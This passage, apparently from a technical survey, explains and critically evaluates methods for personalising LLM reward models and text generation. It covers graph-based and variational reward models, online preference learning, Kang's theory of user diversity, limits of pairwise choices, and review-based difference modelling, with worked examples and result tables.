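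This lets one user's choices influence the weights learned for another, even when the two have no response in common. If Ana and Ben both chose response 1, and Ben and Chloe both chose response 2, then Ana's weights affect the vector for response 1, which affects Ben's weights, which affect the vector for response 2, which affects Chloe's weights. Such chains matter when data is sparse. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, 10,000 simulated users each judged 8 of 25,993 pairs. Two random users had only about a 0.25% chance of having judged the same pair, but each pair had about three judges on average, enough to link many users indirectly.

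The graph covers only responses that someone has judged. To score new text, CoPL trains a language model with one adapter shared by all users and eight others, and uses the user's vector to select one of the eight.

CoPL gives a new user a vector without further training. It finds existing users who chose some of the same responses and takes a weighted average of their vectors, with more weight on users whose predicted preferences better match the new user's choices. Suppose the new user has made two choices, and there are two such existing users, Ana and Ben. If the model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 for Ana, and 0.4 and 0.5 for Ben, the products are 0.56 and 0.20. With the temperature set to 1, Ana's vector gets 74% of the weight and Ben's gets 26%.

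Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on simulated users in two or four groups, where each group judged responses by a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two groups, CoPL scored 63.8% and the pooled model 61.8%. The gap was larger on controversial pairs, where the two groups disagreed. The pooled model scored 49.9% on these, no better than guessing, compared with 74.5% on common pairs, where both groups preferred the same response. VPL scored 50.3% on controversial pairs and 72.7% on common ones. CoPL was also accurate on common pairs, and on controversial pairs it came close to an "oracle" that had a separate model for each group and was told which group each user belonged to. With four groups, CoPL's overall lead over the pooled model was larger, at 62.6% to 56.2%.

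Most of this gain came from the comparison between users. When Choi and colleagues replaced the graph's vectors with an ordinary learned vector for each user, accuracy with four groups fell to 56.8%. Replacing the eight selectable adapters with a simpler design lowered accuracy only to 62.3%. For new users, a weighted average of similar users' vectors gave 61.6% accuracy, while fitting a vector to the new user's own 16 answers gave 59.2%.

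The simulated population suits this method unusually well because each group contained thousands of users with the same priorities, so every new user had others with matching tastes. A real user may share one person's taste for brevity and another's politics, and an average of these neighbours could miss what is unusual about that user.

### The pooled model is hard to beat

Two papers from 2026 compared several of these methods under common conditions and found that the methods often did worse than pooling. Lee and colleagues, whose method is VRF, trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), whose method in *One Adapts to Any* is MRM, mostly used fixed features from a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The PersonalLLM dataset simulates users from the scores of ten reward models, and the table gives results for its most diverse setting. The TL;DR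 results use 150 training pairs for each user in the training group. All figures are prediction accuracies in per cent.

| Method | PersonalLLM, 0.6B | PRISM, 0.6B | PRISM, 8B | TL;DR, 0.6B | TL;DR, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.4 | 60.1 | 64.4 | 60.9 | 68.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 59.2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 67.8 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 66.5 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 68.6 |
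| VRF | 95.3 | 61.8 | – | 62.9 | – |
| MRM | – | – | 64.9 | – | 69.3 |

On PersonalLLM, the earlier methods all did worse than a single reward model pooled across users. Users' preferences overlapped heavily even in this "very diverse" setting, since one reward for everyone predicted 90% of choices. PReF scored 94.4% for users in its training data but only 81.1% for new ones, compared with 90.5% for the pooled model. This may be partly because PReF pulls new users' weights towards zero, so it has to relearn what everybody agrees on from each person's few answers.

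PRISM users held about six conversations on average, which is little to learn from. LoRe did slightly better than pooling on TL;DR, where each person judged many more pairs. PReF's large gains on PRISM came from a version of the dataset filled in with simulated choices, so they are not evidence against these results.

### Better starting points and measures of uncertainty

MRM, or Meta Reward Modeling, keeps the weighted sum but changes the weights a new user starts with. It learns shared initial weights, w₀, that should need only a small adjustment to suit almost anyone. For each user in training, the method takes a gradient step from w₀ using a tenth of that person's choices. It then tests the adjusted weights on the rest and uses the errors to improve both w₀ and the shared features. Users whose choices are hardest to predict count for more in this update. Without the learned initial weights,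 accuracy on PRISM fell from about 65% to 63%, below the pooled model's accuracy.

MRM beat pooling on PRISM by half a percentage point when both used the same underlying features. Cai and colleagues' main figure of 65.3% comes from newer features, which most of the competing methods didn't have. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from personalisation. Each user has only two weights on PRISM, and these move by a single step in training, with a learning rate of 0.001. Unless the features are very large, every user's weights stay close to w₀, and the improvement may come largely from a better shared model.

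Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) also models uncertainty about each user's tastes. An encoder turns each of the user's choices into an estimate of those tastes, with a mean and a variance, and VRF combines the estimates, giving more weight to those with less variance. Suppose one choice gives an estimate with mean 1.0 and variance 0.25, and another gives one with mean −0.5 and variance 1. Their weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 1/1 = 1, so the combined estimate has mean (4 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.5))/5 = 0.7 and variance 1/5 = 0.2.

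VRF then measures the distance between this estimate and a set of shared preference types, each with its own mean and variance, and gives the user larger weights on the nearest types. Lee and colleagues present this as a remedy for estimating each user in isolation, because the types summarise patterns across the population. VRF still compares users with each other only indirectly, through the learned types.

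VRF makes a less confident prediction when a user's types differ on a pair of responses. Suppose a user has equal weights on two types, and response A scores 3 higher than B under the first type but 1 lower under the second. The average difference is 1, which would normally give A a 73% chance of being preferred. The variance between the types is 4, so VRF divides the difference by √(1 + 4π/8) = 1.60, which lowers the chance to 65%. Replacing this rule with the ordinary loss reduced accuracy on PersonalLLM from 95.3% to 92.6%.

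A weakness of this uncertainty estimate is that it doesn't depend on whether the guesses agree. In the example with two choices, the combined variance would be 0.2 even if the guesses contradicted each other. More choices make the system more certain even when they are inconsistent, unless the encoder happens to give those choices high variances.

### Learning from users as they arrive

All these methods assume the developer has already collected choices from many people. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) starts with no data. Users arrive one at a time, ask 24 questions each, and leave. For each question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples, and the user chooses between an answer in each style.

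The CODuel method again gives each user a weight vector, here for features of a style and a question. After each session, it updates a population model, which describes how weights vary across users as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. The estimate for the next user starts from this model, and each choice shifts it towards that person's own tastes. The mixture includes a broad component centred on zero to allow for users unlike any earlier ones. CODuel may also show a slightly worse pair if the user's choice would provide information that helps with later questions.

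Puech and colleagues measure regret, the total amount by which the two displayed answers fall short of the user's best option. If the user's best style is worth 1.0 and the system shows styles worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The system must show two different styles, so if the second-best is worth 0.9, a regret of 0.1 is unavoidable and the remaining 0.4 is excess.

On three groups of new simulated students, CODuel had 44% to 48% less excess regret than random pairs would cause. The same learner without information from other users had 27% to 30% less. CODuel's advantage over this learner grew as more students arrived. Its excess regret per student was 14% to 16% lower in the first quarter of arrivals and 27% to 31% lower in the last.

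Results depend on how the method describes the population. HierTS, an existing method that learns the population's average weights, removed only 23% of excess regret on one group, less than learning each student alone did. In CODuel, a single bell-shaped distribution with a learned spread worked as well as the full mixture, but a single tight type without that spread raised excess regret by 9% to 30% on the three test groups. How much users vary, and in which directions, determines how quickly the system should move away from the average.

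These students were simulated by a language model from written profiles, and the same model both made their choices and supplied the utilities used to measure regret. As a check, two of the paper's authors judged 204 comparisons. The model's judgments matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 70% of the time. This suggests the model can judge what a described student would like, but it doesn't show whether real students differ in the same ways.

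CODuel can also stop using other people's data. Before each choice, it predicts the outcome both with the population model and from the current user's choices alone. It uses the population model to select pairs only after at least eight sessions, and only if that model has predicted completed users' choices better by a set margin. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, transfer without this check raised excess regret by 13%, while CODuel with the check did about as well as learning each user's preferences separately. But the check averages over past users, so it can allow transfer that helps most people and harms someone with unusual tastes.

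## How different users must be for a personal reward to be learned

The methods in the last section learn their features from existing users' choices. If none of those users cares about a quality such as formality, their choices contain no information about it, and the features may not capture the preferences of a later user who does. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to state exactly how varied users must be for a shared reward model to learn efficiently, partly to explain why personalised models beat pooled ones in some studies but not others. Kang claims that a form of user diversity is both necessary and sufficient. The sufficiency claim holds, but the necessity claim is trivial because the paper's other assumptions already guarantee that diversity.

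### Which features users' choices reveal

Kang uses the factorised reward, w_u · φ(x, y), with a fixed set of users. Suppose the model has every user's weights right but its features for some response are off by g. User u's reward is then off by w_u · g, and the squared error, averaged over users, is:

E[(w_u · g)²] = gᵀGg, where G = E[w_u w_uᵀ]

Multiplying a user's weight vector by its own transpose gives a square matrix, and G is the average of these matrices over users. For a user with weights (a, b), the matrix has a² and b² on its diagonal and ab in the other two places.

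Two users who weight length and formality as (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) give a G with 0.625 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. An error of 1 in the length feature produces an average squared error of 0.625 in their rewards, but an error of any size in the formality feature produces none. However many choices these users make, we can't tell from their choices whether the model has learned formality correctly. If we add a third user with weights (0, 1), the diagonal of G becomes 0.417 and 0.333, and an error of 1 in formality produces an average squared error of 0.333. G now has full rank, so gᵀGg is positive for every nonzero error g, and any mistake in the features changes at least one user's rewards.

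Full rank is different from disagreement. Users with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) disagree about every pair of responses that differ in length, but their choices reveal nothing about formality. Users with weights (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both like long, formal answers and would often agree, but their G has full rank. The rank of G can't exceed the number of users, so a model with six features needs at least six users.

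Kang's diversity condition is weaker than full rank because it ignores errors that make no difference to the responses existing users receive. It applies to alternative models whose weights are within a distance r of the true ones but which still reduce users' reward by at least a set amount. The smallest average value of gᵀGg among these models must stay above zero as r shrinks. Kang proves that full rank implies this condition.

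### What the theorems claim

In the online version of the problem, a random user asks a random question in each round, sees a few responses and picks one. The learner then refits the features and every user's weights to all the choices so far. The learner is "greedy", meaning it never shows a response just to gather information.

Regret in a round is the reward of the best response for the user minus the reward of the response that the learned model ranks first. If the best response has a reward of 1.0 and the top-ranked response has a reward of 0.7, the regret is 0.3. This measure is lenient because the system samples the responses it shows, and some of them will have lower rewards than the top-ranked response. Kang notes that a regret measure that includes this randomness can keep growing.

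All the theorems assume two conditions. C1 requires rewards to vary continuously and the set of models considered to be compact, which roughly means that the set is bounded and contains its own limits. C2 requires each user's best response to beat every other response by at least a fixed margin, for almost every prompt and under every model in the set.

With Regret(T) for the expected total over T rounds, the online results are:

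if diversity holds: Regret(T) ≤ C for every T
if diversity fails: worst-case Regret(T) ≥ c log T for all large enough T

Under the first, the bounded-regret theorem, the greedy learner's total loss from mistakes stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. The second applies to any learner whose sampling probabilities stay within a constant factor of the reference model's. That learner's total loss keeps growing, but slowly, since log T only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

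Bounded regret is possible because, under C2, a model's expected regret per round is either zero or above a fixed minimum. For example, if the margin is 0.2 and any two models that recommend different responses do so for at least 5% of combinations of user and prompt, any nonzero expected regret is at least 0.01 per round. Kang shows that the probability of still having a model with nonzero expected regret after t rounds falls exponentially with t, so the expected number of rounds with such a model is finite.

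In the offline version, the learner learns from n choices between responses sampled from the reference model. Expected regret is at most A e^(−cn), where A and c depend on the set of models. Reaching a regret of ε therefore takes O(log(1/ε)) choices. If cutting regret by a factor of ten takes 5,000 more choices, cutting it by another factor of ten takes another 5,000. Kang also proves that no learner can improve on this logarithmic rate in general.

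These guarantees may be of little use with realistic amounts of data. Suppose users choose between two responses, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and every model the data must rule out has a prediction loss at least 0.01 above the true model's. The offline proof then requires about 9 million choices, times a logarithmic factor. The number actually needed could be far lower, because the proof uses worst-case bounds.

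### Why the condition cannot fail

The offline theorem relies on a gap in prediction loss rather than on diversity: any model that causes users at least a given amount of regret must also predict their choices worse than the true model by at least some fixed amount. Kang proves in an appendix that C1 and C2 alone guarantee this gap, and also that the gap is equivalent to diversity under the same two conditions. Diversity therefore holds whenever C1 and C2 do. The lower bound, however, assumes C1, C2 and a failure of diversity, and no set of models satisfies all three.

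If a wrong model predicts existing users' choices as well as the true model, it must give their responses the same rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. It then recommends the same responses, so users are no worse off. The only remaining possibility to rule out is a sequence of models that keep recommending worse responses while their predictions get ever closer to the truth. Because the set of models is compact, such a sequence would have a limit in the set. That limit would predict perfectly but still recommend worse responses, which is impossible.

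The model may get formality completely wrong for the two users who care only about length, but both still receive the right responses because neither gives it any weight. Their regret is bounded even though G doesn't have full rank.

The bounded-regret and offline theorems hold despite this objection, and they become slightly stronger because they no longer need a separate assumption about users. A lack of diversity among users could still slow learning by shrinking the gap in prediction loss, but the lower bound doesn't prove this.

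C2 is also a demanding assumption. As a user's weight on length moves from positive to negative, their best response switches from a long one to a short one, and at the switch the two are tied. C2 excludes every model near such a tie, so the set of possible models must have gaps. Kang defends the margin on the grounds that people's judgements of nearly equal responses are unreliable. But in open-ended writing, the best response usually has near copies that differ by a word, and it is hard to believe that it beats them all by a fixed margin.

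Kang's simulations don't test whether the condition is necessary either, because none of them had a low-rank population for comparison. The main simulation has ten users, ten features, and 100 prompts and 100 possible responses per user. In one run, the model made its last mistake in round 102,781 of 400,000. In another, it was still making occasional mistakes after round 379,000, although total regret had almost stopped growing. G had full rank in these runs and in the offline simulations with 10, 50 and 100 users. The paper also reports a "diversity diagnostic" of 17.46 as confirmation that its condition holds, but this number can be positive even if users differ on only one feature.

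### When a new user arrives

Full rank matters most for people outside the training data, whom these theorems do not cover. If G has full rank, any new user's weights are a linear combination of existing users' weights, and the new user's reward is the same combination of their rewards. Ben, from the last section, had weights of (−0.4, 0.8). A model that has learned the rewards of users with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) can obtain Ben's reward by adding −0.4 times the first reward to 0.8 times the second. If the only other users had weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), no combination of their rewards would give formality any weight.

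Kang compares full rank to a standard assumption in transfer learning, the study of how training on some tasks helps with others. The assumption is that the training tasks cover everything a later task needs. One could test the idea by training one model on a low-rank population and another on a full-rank one, then comparing how well they serve new users.

A full-rank G doesn't guarantee accurate rewards. Users at (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) give G full rank, but the model must learn about formality from the small difference between them. To obtain the reward of a new user at (0, 1), it would subtract the first user's reward from the second's and multiply by ten. If the two learned rewards were each off by 0.05 in opposite directions, the new user's reward would be off by 1.0.

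### What choices between two responses hide

Kang's learner knows who made each choice and eventually sees many choices from every user. If each person answers only once, knowing who answered doesn't help, and a developer can at most learn how tastes vary across the population. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that even this can be impossible to learn from choices between two responses, however many people answer.

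Their proof uses a population in which half the users have weights w and half have −w. If d is the difference in features between two responses, the share of people who choose the first is:

½σ(w · d) + ½σ(−w · d) = ½

The result is 50% for every pair, whatever w is. A population split evenly between people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones produces the same data as a population that doesn't care about length.

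Adding a third response makes it possible to distinguish users who are split over length from users who are indifferent to it. Suppose a long, a medium and a short answer have length features of 2, 0 and −2, and users' weights on length are either 1 or −1. The first group chooses the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%, and the second group does the reverse. Across two equally large groups, the shares are 44%, 12% and 44%. Indifferent users would choose each answer a third of the time, so the medium answer's low share shows that users are split.

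For the general case, Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics theorem showing that, with unlimited users, one choice per person from three or more options is enough to identify the distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the options' features vary in every direction around zero, that the weights be independent of which options people see, and that extreme weights be rare enough. It also assumes that the developer knows the features, whereas the methods in the last section have to learn them.

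Two-way choices also work if each user makes many of them. The developer can solve for a user's weights once the pairs that user has judged differ in enough directions, which takes at least as many pairs as there are features. This requirement resembles the rank condition on G, but it applies to the pairs one user sees. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the user's probability of choosing each response, which is hard to estimate from one answer.

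Chidambaram and colleagues tested the difference with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one choice per user. Their method, EM-DPO, trains a separate model for each type of user without knowing each user's type. It estimates the probability that a user belongs to each type from how well that type's model predicts their choice, then weights the training data by these probabilities, and repeats both steps. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

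| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models with known types | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but slightly reduced it for the third. Even for the opposites, accuracy was far lower than when users' types were known. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since a choice from three shows that one response was preferred to two others. The test also used whichever trained model suited each personality best, so it didn't measure whether the method could assign a user to the right type.

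Identifying user types doesn't always help much. In a second experiment, simulated users from four countries each answered 32 survey questions. One model for everyone averaged 73.0% across the countries, EM-DPO averaged 73.5%, and separate models trained with the countries known averaged 74.0%.

Anonymous choices between two responses can also mislead about the population's average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of users slightly prefer response B, with rewards of 1 for B and 0.5 for A. The other 10% find B offensive, with rewards of −10 for B and 0.5 for A. The average reward is 0.5 for A and −0.1 for B, yet B wins 56% of choices. B would win the same share if every user's reward for B were about 0.24 higher than for A. More generally, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous two-way choices reveal the overall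 direction of preference, but that some differences in the sources of disagreement can't be detected from them.

Asking everyone twice would separate these two populations, because 35% of users in the first population would choose B both times, compared with 31% in the second. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that no fixed number of repetitions is always enough. For any such number, there are two populations that produce identical data but whose average rewards rank the responses in opposite orders.

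PRISM's ratings already include comparisons of three or more responses. The advantage disappears if a developer splits these into separate pairs and discards the record of which user made each comparison.

### How many raters

The bound by Barreto and colleagues, whose main term appeared in the last section, gives a sense of how many people a dataset needs. For a fixed model, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ:

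|population loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m)[g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

With the earlier values of 0.10 for V_within and 0.05 for V_between, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.077 for 100 raters (m) making 20 choices each (n). Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 4,300 raters with the same number of choices each.

With many raters, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes about four times as many people. A second bound covers a model that training has selected from a larger set. It replaces g with a quantity that grows with the logarithm of the set's size, so the extra data a user-aware model needs doesn't grow in proportion to its flexibility.

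As the last section showed, the bound favours many raters making one choice each. But if each choice is between two responses, this design can't separate opposite tastes. The results are compatible because the bound only measures how closely the training loss matches the population loss. In a population split between w and −w, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has the same loss in training as in the population, but it predicts no user's choices better than chance. A developer who wants many raters with one answer each should therefore ask them to choose among at least three responses.

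Differences between raters make this bound larger, because a sample of varied people represents the population less reliably. For example, if 5% of users care about formality, a random sample of 20 raters has a 36% chance of including none of them, which would leave the model with no evidence about formality from anyone who values it. With 100 raters, the chance falls to 0.6%. But differences between raters can also raise the rank of G and make the features useful to more newcomers.

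## Describing a user or group by comparison with others

A shared reward model compares users only indirectly, through its features. Other methods directly compare the target user's texts with other people's, turn the differences into a written description or a vector, and give it to the language model when it writes. Most of this work uses product reviews, because many people review the same product.

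### Comparing reviews of the same item

*Measuring What Makes You Unique* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Difference-aware Personalization Learning (DPL), which writes a review of a new item in the target user's style. It first retrieves eight of the user's past reviews by keyword search. For each one, it collects other people's reviews of the same item, converts them to embeddings (vectors that represent their content) and sorts them into five clusters. It leaves out the target user's cluster and takes the most central user from each of the other four.

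A language model then compares the target user's review with those four on three dimensions: writing style (vocabulary and sentence structure), emotional style (positive, negative or neutral) and semantic style (how dense and logical the text is). Finally, it summarises the eight comparisons and the user's own reviews into a profile, which goes into the prompt.

DPL compares reviews of the same item to control for topic. If it compared a review of the film *Aquaman* with a review of a cookbook, the biggest difference would be the subject. Most *Aquaman* reviews will mention the sea and the film's star, Jason Momoa, so those words do little to distinguish one reviewer from another. If one person complains in short, chatty sentences and four others analyse the villains at length, the contrast probably comes from the reviewers.

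This control has limits. People choose what they review, so comparing fans of free jazz with each other can't show that the target user likes free jazz. A single harsh review may also reflect a bad film more than a harsh reviewer, so DPL needs reviews of several items.

Qiu and colleagues tested DPL on Amazon reviews in three categories, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for every role. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores. CICL gives the summariser another user's review as a contrast, and Persona-DB adds a similar user's review to the prompt.

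| Method | Films and TV | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.228 | 0.240 | 0.271 |
| User's own reviews in the prompt | 0.284 | 0.291 | 0.324 |
| Summary of the user's own reviews | 0.284 | 0.296 | 0.318 |
| CICL | 0.287 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Persona-DB | 0.283 | 0.294 | 0.327 |
| DPL | 0.294 | 0.307 | 0.332 |

DPL scored highest in all three categories, but most of its advantage over no personalisation comes from the user's own history. Going from a summary of that history to DPL accounts for only 15% to 22% of the total gain.

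It is also unclear how much of that step comes from the comparison. On books, choosing the other users at random lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.3318 to 0.3299, and so did choosing the least similar users. Both drops are smaller than the standard deviation across sampling temperatures, which was 0.0047. Removing the three dimensions lowered the score to 0.3235, about the same as putting the user's reviews in the prompt. The dimensions therefore mattered more than the choice of other users. None of these tests applied the three dimensions to the user's reviews alone, so DPL may do well because it describes the user more carefully, whether or not it compares them with others.

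Qiu and colleagues also split users into two halves by how far their average embedding was from everyone's average. The gain from DPL was larger for the more unusual half. However, this gain is relative to no personalisation, and a generic review probably suits unusual users worst, so a method that used only the user's own history might show the same pattern.

### Subtracting embeddings

A language model may overlook differences that are hard to put into words, and other people's reviews make the prompt long. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, therefore compare embeddings directly. Their method, DEP, takes the embedding e of the user's review and subtracts from it the embedding e_j of each of the m other reviews of that item, then averages the results:

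e_diff = (1/m) Σ_j (e − e_j)

Suppose an embedding had two numbers, one for enthusiasm and one for detail. The target user's review is at (0.8, 0.3), and two other users' reviews are at (0.7, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.7). The target's differences from these are (0.1, −0.6) and (−0.1, −0.4), which average to (0, −0.5). The target user's review is as enthusiastic as the others on average, and it stands out only by being less detailed. The numbers in a real embedding seldom correspond to traits that we can name.

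If an embedding is roughly the sum of a part for the item and a part for the reviewer, the subtraction cancels the item's part. But averaging can hide differences between reviewers. If the other two reviewers' enthusiasm were 0.1 and 0.9 and the target user's were 0.5, the average difference would be zero, although the target user resembles neither. DPL compares the user with each person separately, so it could detect these differences.

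DEP gives the language model both the difference and the original embedding, because the difference alone loses the user's enthusiasm. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent its input with few active numbers, compresses each of them. A second small network turns the results into soft prompts, which are vectors placed among the word vectors of the prompt. Training leaves the language model fixed and adjusts the two small networks so that the model gives a higher probability to the review the user wrote.

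The next table uses METEOR, a word-overlap score that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. All the methods used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the text of some of the user's reviews.

| Method | Books | Films and TV | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.246 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| DEP, user's own embeddings only | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.227 |
| DEP, differences only | 0.278 | 0.213 | 0.211 |
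| DEP, both | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

DEP scored 0.036 to 0.070 higher than DPL, but adding the differences between users raised DEP's score by only 0.005 to 0.010. Most of DEP's lead must come from something else, probably from training on reviews, which DPL doesn't do. On books, replacing the sparse autoencoder with an ordinary one lowered the score by 0.016, three times as much as removing the differences between users did.

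The differences helped more when the prompt didn't contain the user's reviews. Without those reviews, the user's own embeddings scored 0.172 on books, slightly below the score with no personalisation, and adding the differences raised this to 0.223. Some of this gain could come from having twice as many soft prompts. Subtracting reviews of unrelated items instead would test whether the comparison caused the gain.

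### Letting the model choose what to compare

DPL's three dimensions may not include whatever is unusual about a particular user. In *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) ask the language model to choose and define the dimensions itself and to explain each difference. A second pass discards differences that look invalid. Their method, DRP, requires no training. They tested it with ordinary Qwen2.5 models and with DeepSeek models that write out their reasoning before answering, in four sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

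DRP's largest gain over DPL was on books, in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on matching sequences of up to four words. DPL scored 5.65, and DRP with the largest reasoning model scored 6.95, 23% higher. However, DPL used a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters. At that size, DRP scored 6.20 with the ordinary model and 6.28 with the reasoning model, so reasoning added little.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the reasoning models scored higher in only 13 of 32 comparisons across two datasets, four model sizes and four measures. This doesn't support the paper's statement that they did better in most cases. They scored higher in none of the eight comparisons at 7 billion parameters. Their clearest advantage was on the books dataset at 32 billion, where they scored higher on all four measures.

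DRP succeeds with free dimensions, which seems to conflict with DPL's ablation, where removing the fixed dimensions lowered the score. This may be because DRP makes the model define its dimensions and check the results, whereas DPL's ablation just removed the guidance. Chen and colleagues didn't test DRP without the checking step, so we can't tell which part matters.

BLEU was higher for models that found more distinct, valid differences. This doesn't prove that finding more differences improved the reviews, because a larger model may also describe each difference more accurately.

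### Steering the model away from other users

*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison inside the model. Its method, GLASS, adds two vectors to the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) as the model writes. The first vector summarises only the target user's own texts. The second comes from comparing the target user with others, and GLASS computes a separate one for each type of request in the user's history.

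To compute the second vector, GLASS shows the model five examples of the target user's writing, followed by the text that the user wrote in response to a past request. It then shows the model five examples by randomly chosen auxiliary users and lets it write its own response to the same request. GLASS subtracts the average activations for the model's response from those for the user's response. It averages the differences over several requests, using only requests where the target user's examples helped the model more than the auxiliary users' examples did.

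Both texts respond to the same request, but the examples that precede them may be about different subjects. GLASS doesn't match auxiliary users' examples by topic, so the vector can reflect the target user's subjects as well as their style. Chen and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to reduce this problem for the first vector, but they compute the second from ordinary activations. The subtraction also compares a person's writing with a model's, so the result, like CoPE's reward, includes whatever distinguishes people in general from the model.

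With Llama-3-8B and 200 users, GLASS had a ROUGE-L score of 0.164 on headlines, compared with 0.151 for OPPU. GLASS scored 0.155 without the comparison vector and 0.138 without the vector from the user's own texts. The same order held for paper titles. Chen and colleagues report a large drop when they used only the target user's half of the subtraction. That test doesn't show whether using other users' examples in the other half worked better than using no examples there.

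### Borrowing from similar users

Comparison can't reveal a trait that never appears in a user's history. Someone who has reviewed only guitar strings may write funny reviews of novels. A system can guess such traits from similar users. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasts between users to decide which traits to consider and similarities to fill in the missing ones.

Their system clusters users and asks a language model to contrast the clusters and name the facets on which they differ. For books, these were engagement, genre preference, critical tone, review length and diversity of themes. The model then summarises each user on each facet and rates the evidence from "none" to "strong". CoPersona links users who are similar on a facet and adds their summaries to the prompt. It also blends embeddings, with a weight γ between 0 and 1 that grows with the strength of the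 evidence:

γ × (user's own embedding) + (1 − γ) × (average of similar users' embeddings)

Another network turns this blend into soft prompts. Suppose a user's humour level, estimated from a few reviews, is 0.1, the average for similar users is 0.7, and γ is 0.2. The blend is 0.02 + 0.56 = 0.58, so CoPersona treats the user as fairly humorous. Subtracting the same average, as DEP does, would give −0.6 and mark the user as unusually serious.

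Whether to borrow from similar users or contrast the user with them depends partly on the length of the user's history. Suppose the humour in single reviews varies around a user's true level with a variance of 1, and similar users' true levels vary around their average with a variance of 0.25. The best weight on the average of the user's own n reviews is then 0.25/(0.25 + 1/n), which is 0.20 for one review and 0.75 for twelve. Borrowing therefore helps most when the history is short and the similar users are close to the user. It does harm when the user differs from them, because it removes the trait that should be personal. Contrasting makes more sense when there is enough evidence to establish a trait and the problem is to tell whether it is unusual.

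The experiments fit this reasoning only loosely. DPL beat Persona-DB for users with long histories, averaging about 35 to 41 reviews. But Qiu and colleagues adapted Persona-DB to their task by adding one similar user's review, which may not show how well borrowing from similar users can work.

Zhang and colleagues built three further datasets in which users had only 12 to 18 earlier reviews on average. On musical instruments, DEP's ROUGE-1 was 0.232, below the 0.239 scored without personalisation, as one would expect if differences between users are unreliable when estimated from so few reviews. CoPersona scored 0.245, the same as retrieving the user's own reviews, and its METEOR score of 0.176 was the lowest of all the methods. It did better on video games, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.293 against DEP's 0.266, and on sports equipment, with 0.300 against 0.284.

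CoPersona also beat DEP on all three of the original categories. On books, its METEOR score was 0.335, compared with 0.301 for DEP. These results don't show that borrowing is better than contrasting, because CoPersona fine-tunes the language model with a LoRA adapter and DEP leaves it fixed. There is some evidence that the neighbours themselves help, since removing their summaries from the prompt lowered CoPersona's score on books to 0.315, and scores rose as the number of neighbours increased from zero to three. Removing the soft prompts lowered the score further, to 0.289, but that also removed information about the user's own facets. These tests used only the books dataset, which has 317 samples, compared with 1,925 for films and TV.

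### Comparing groups and training on the result

A group supplies far more data than one person. *Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) compares groups using conversations from Microsoft Copilot and from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its method, GPA, contrasts novice programmers with expert ones and, among people who wanted help with creative writing, those in the United States with those in China.

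GPA infers preferences from how users react to answers, so it doesn't need ratings. A language model judges whether the user was satisfied with each answer and infers what they liked or disliked. GPA sorts these preferences by group and by type of request. The model then compares a batch from each group, describes how they differ, and rates the size of each difference on a five-point scale. Differences above a threshold go into a rubric, a short list of what each group wants from that type of request. If no difference is large enough, the rubric is empty and GPA doesn't change the response.

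A language model asked to find differences will often find some, even between two random samples. To test for this, Mondal and colleagues shuffled the expert and novice labels, and the number of valid rubric items fell sharply, often to zero. This suggests that the rubrics reflected real differences between the groups, although a language model also judged which items were valid. The same test would be useful for DPL and DRP, which always prompt a language model to describe how the target user differs from others.

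GPA can either add a rubric to the prompt (GPA-CT) or use it to build training pairs (GPA-FT). Suppose a novice liked a step-by-step explanation of why a program can't find its settings file. GPA-FT has a language model rewrite the explanation for experts, perhaps making it terser and assuming more knowledge, and uses the new version as the rejected response. If the novice had instead disliked the explanation, the language model would rewrite it for novices, and the new version would be the preferred response. GPA-FT then trains a separate model for each group with DPO.

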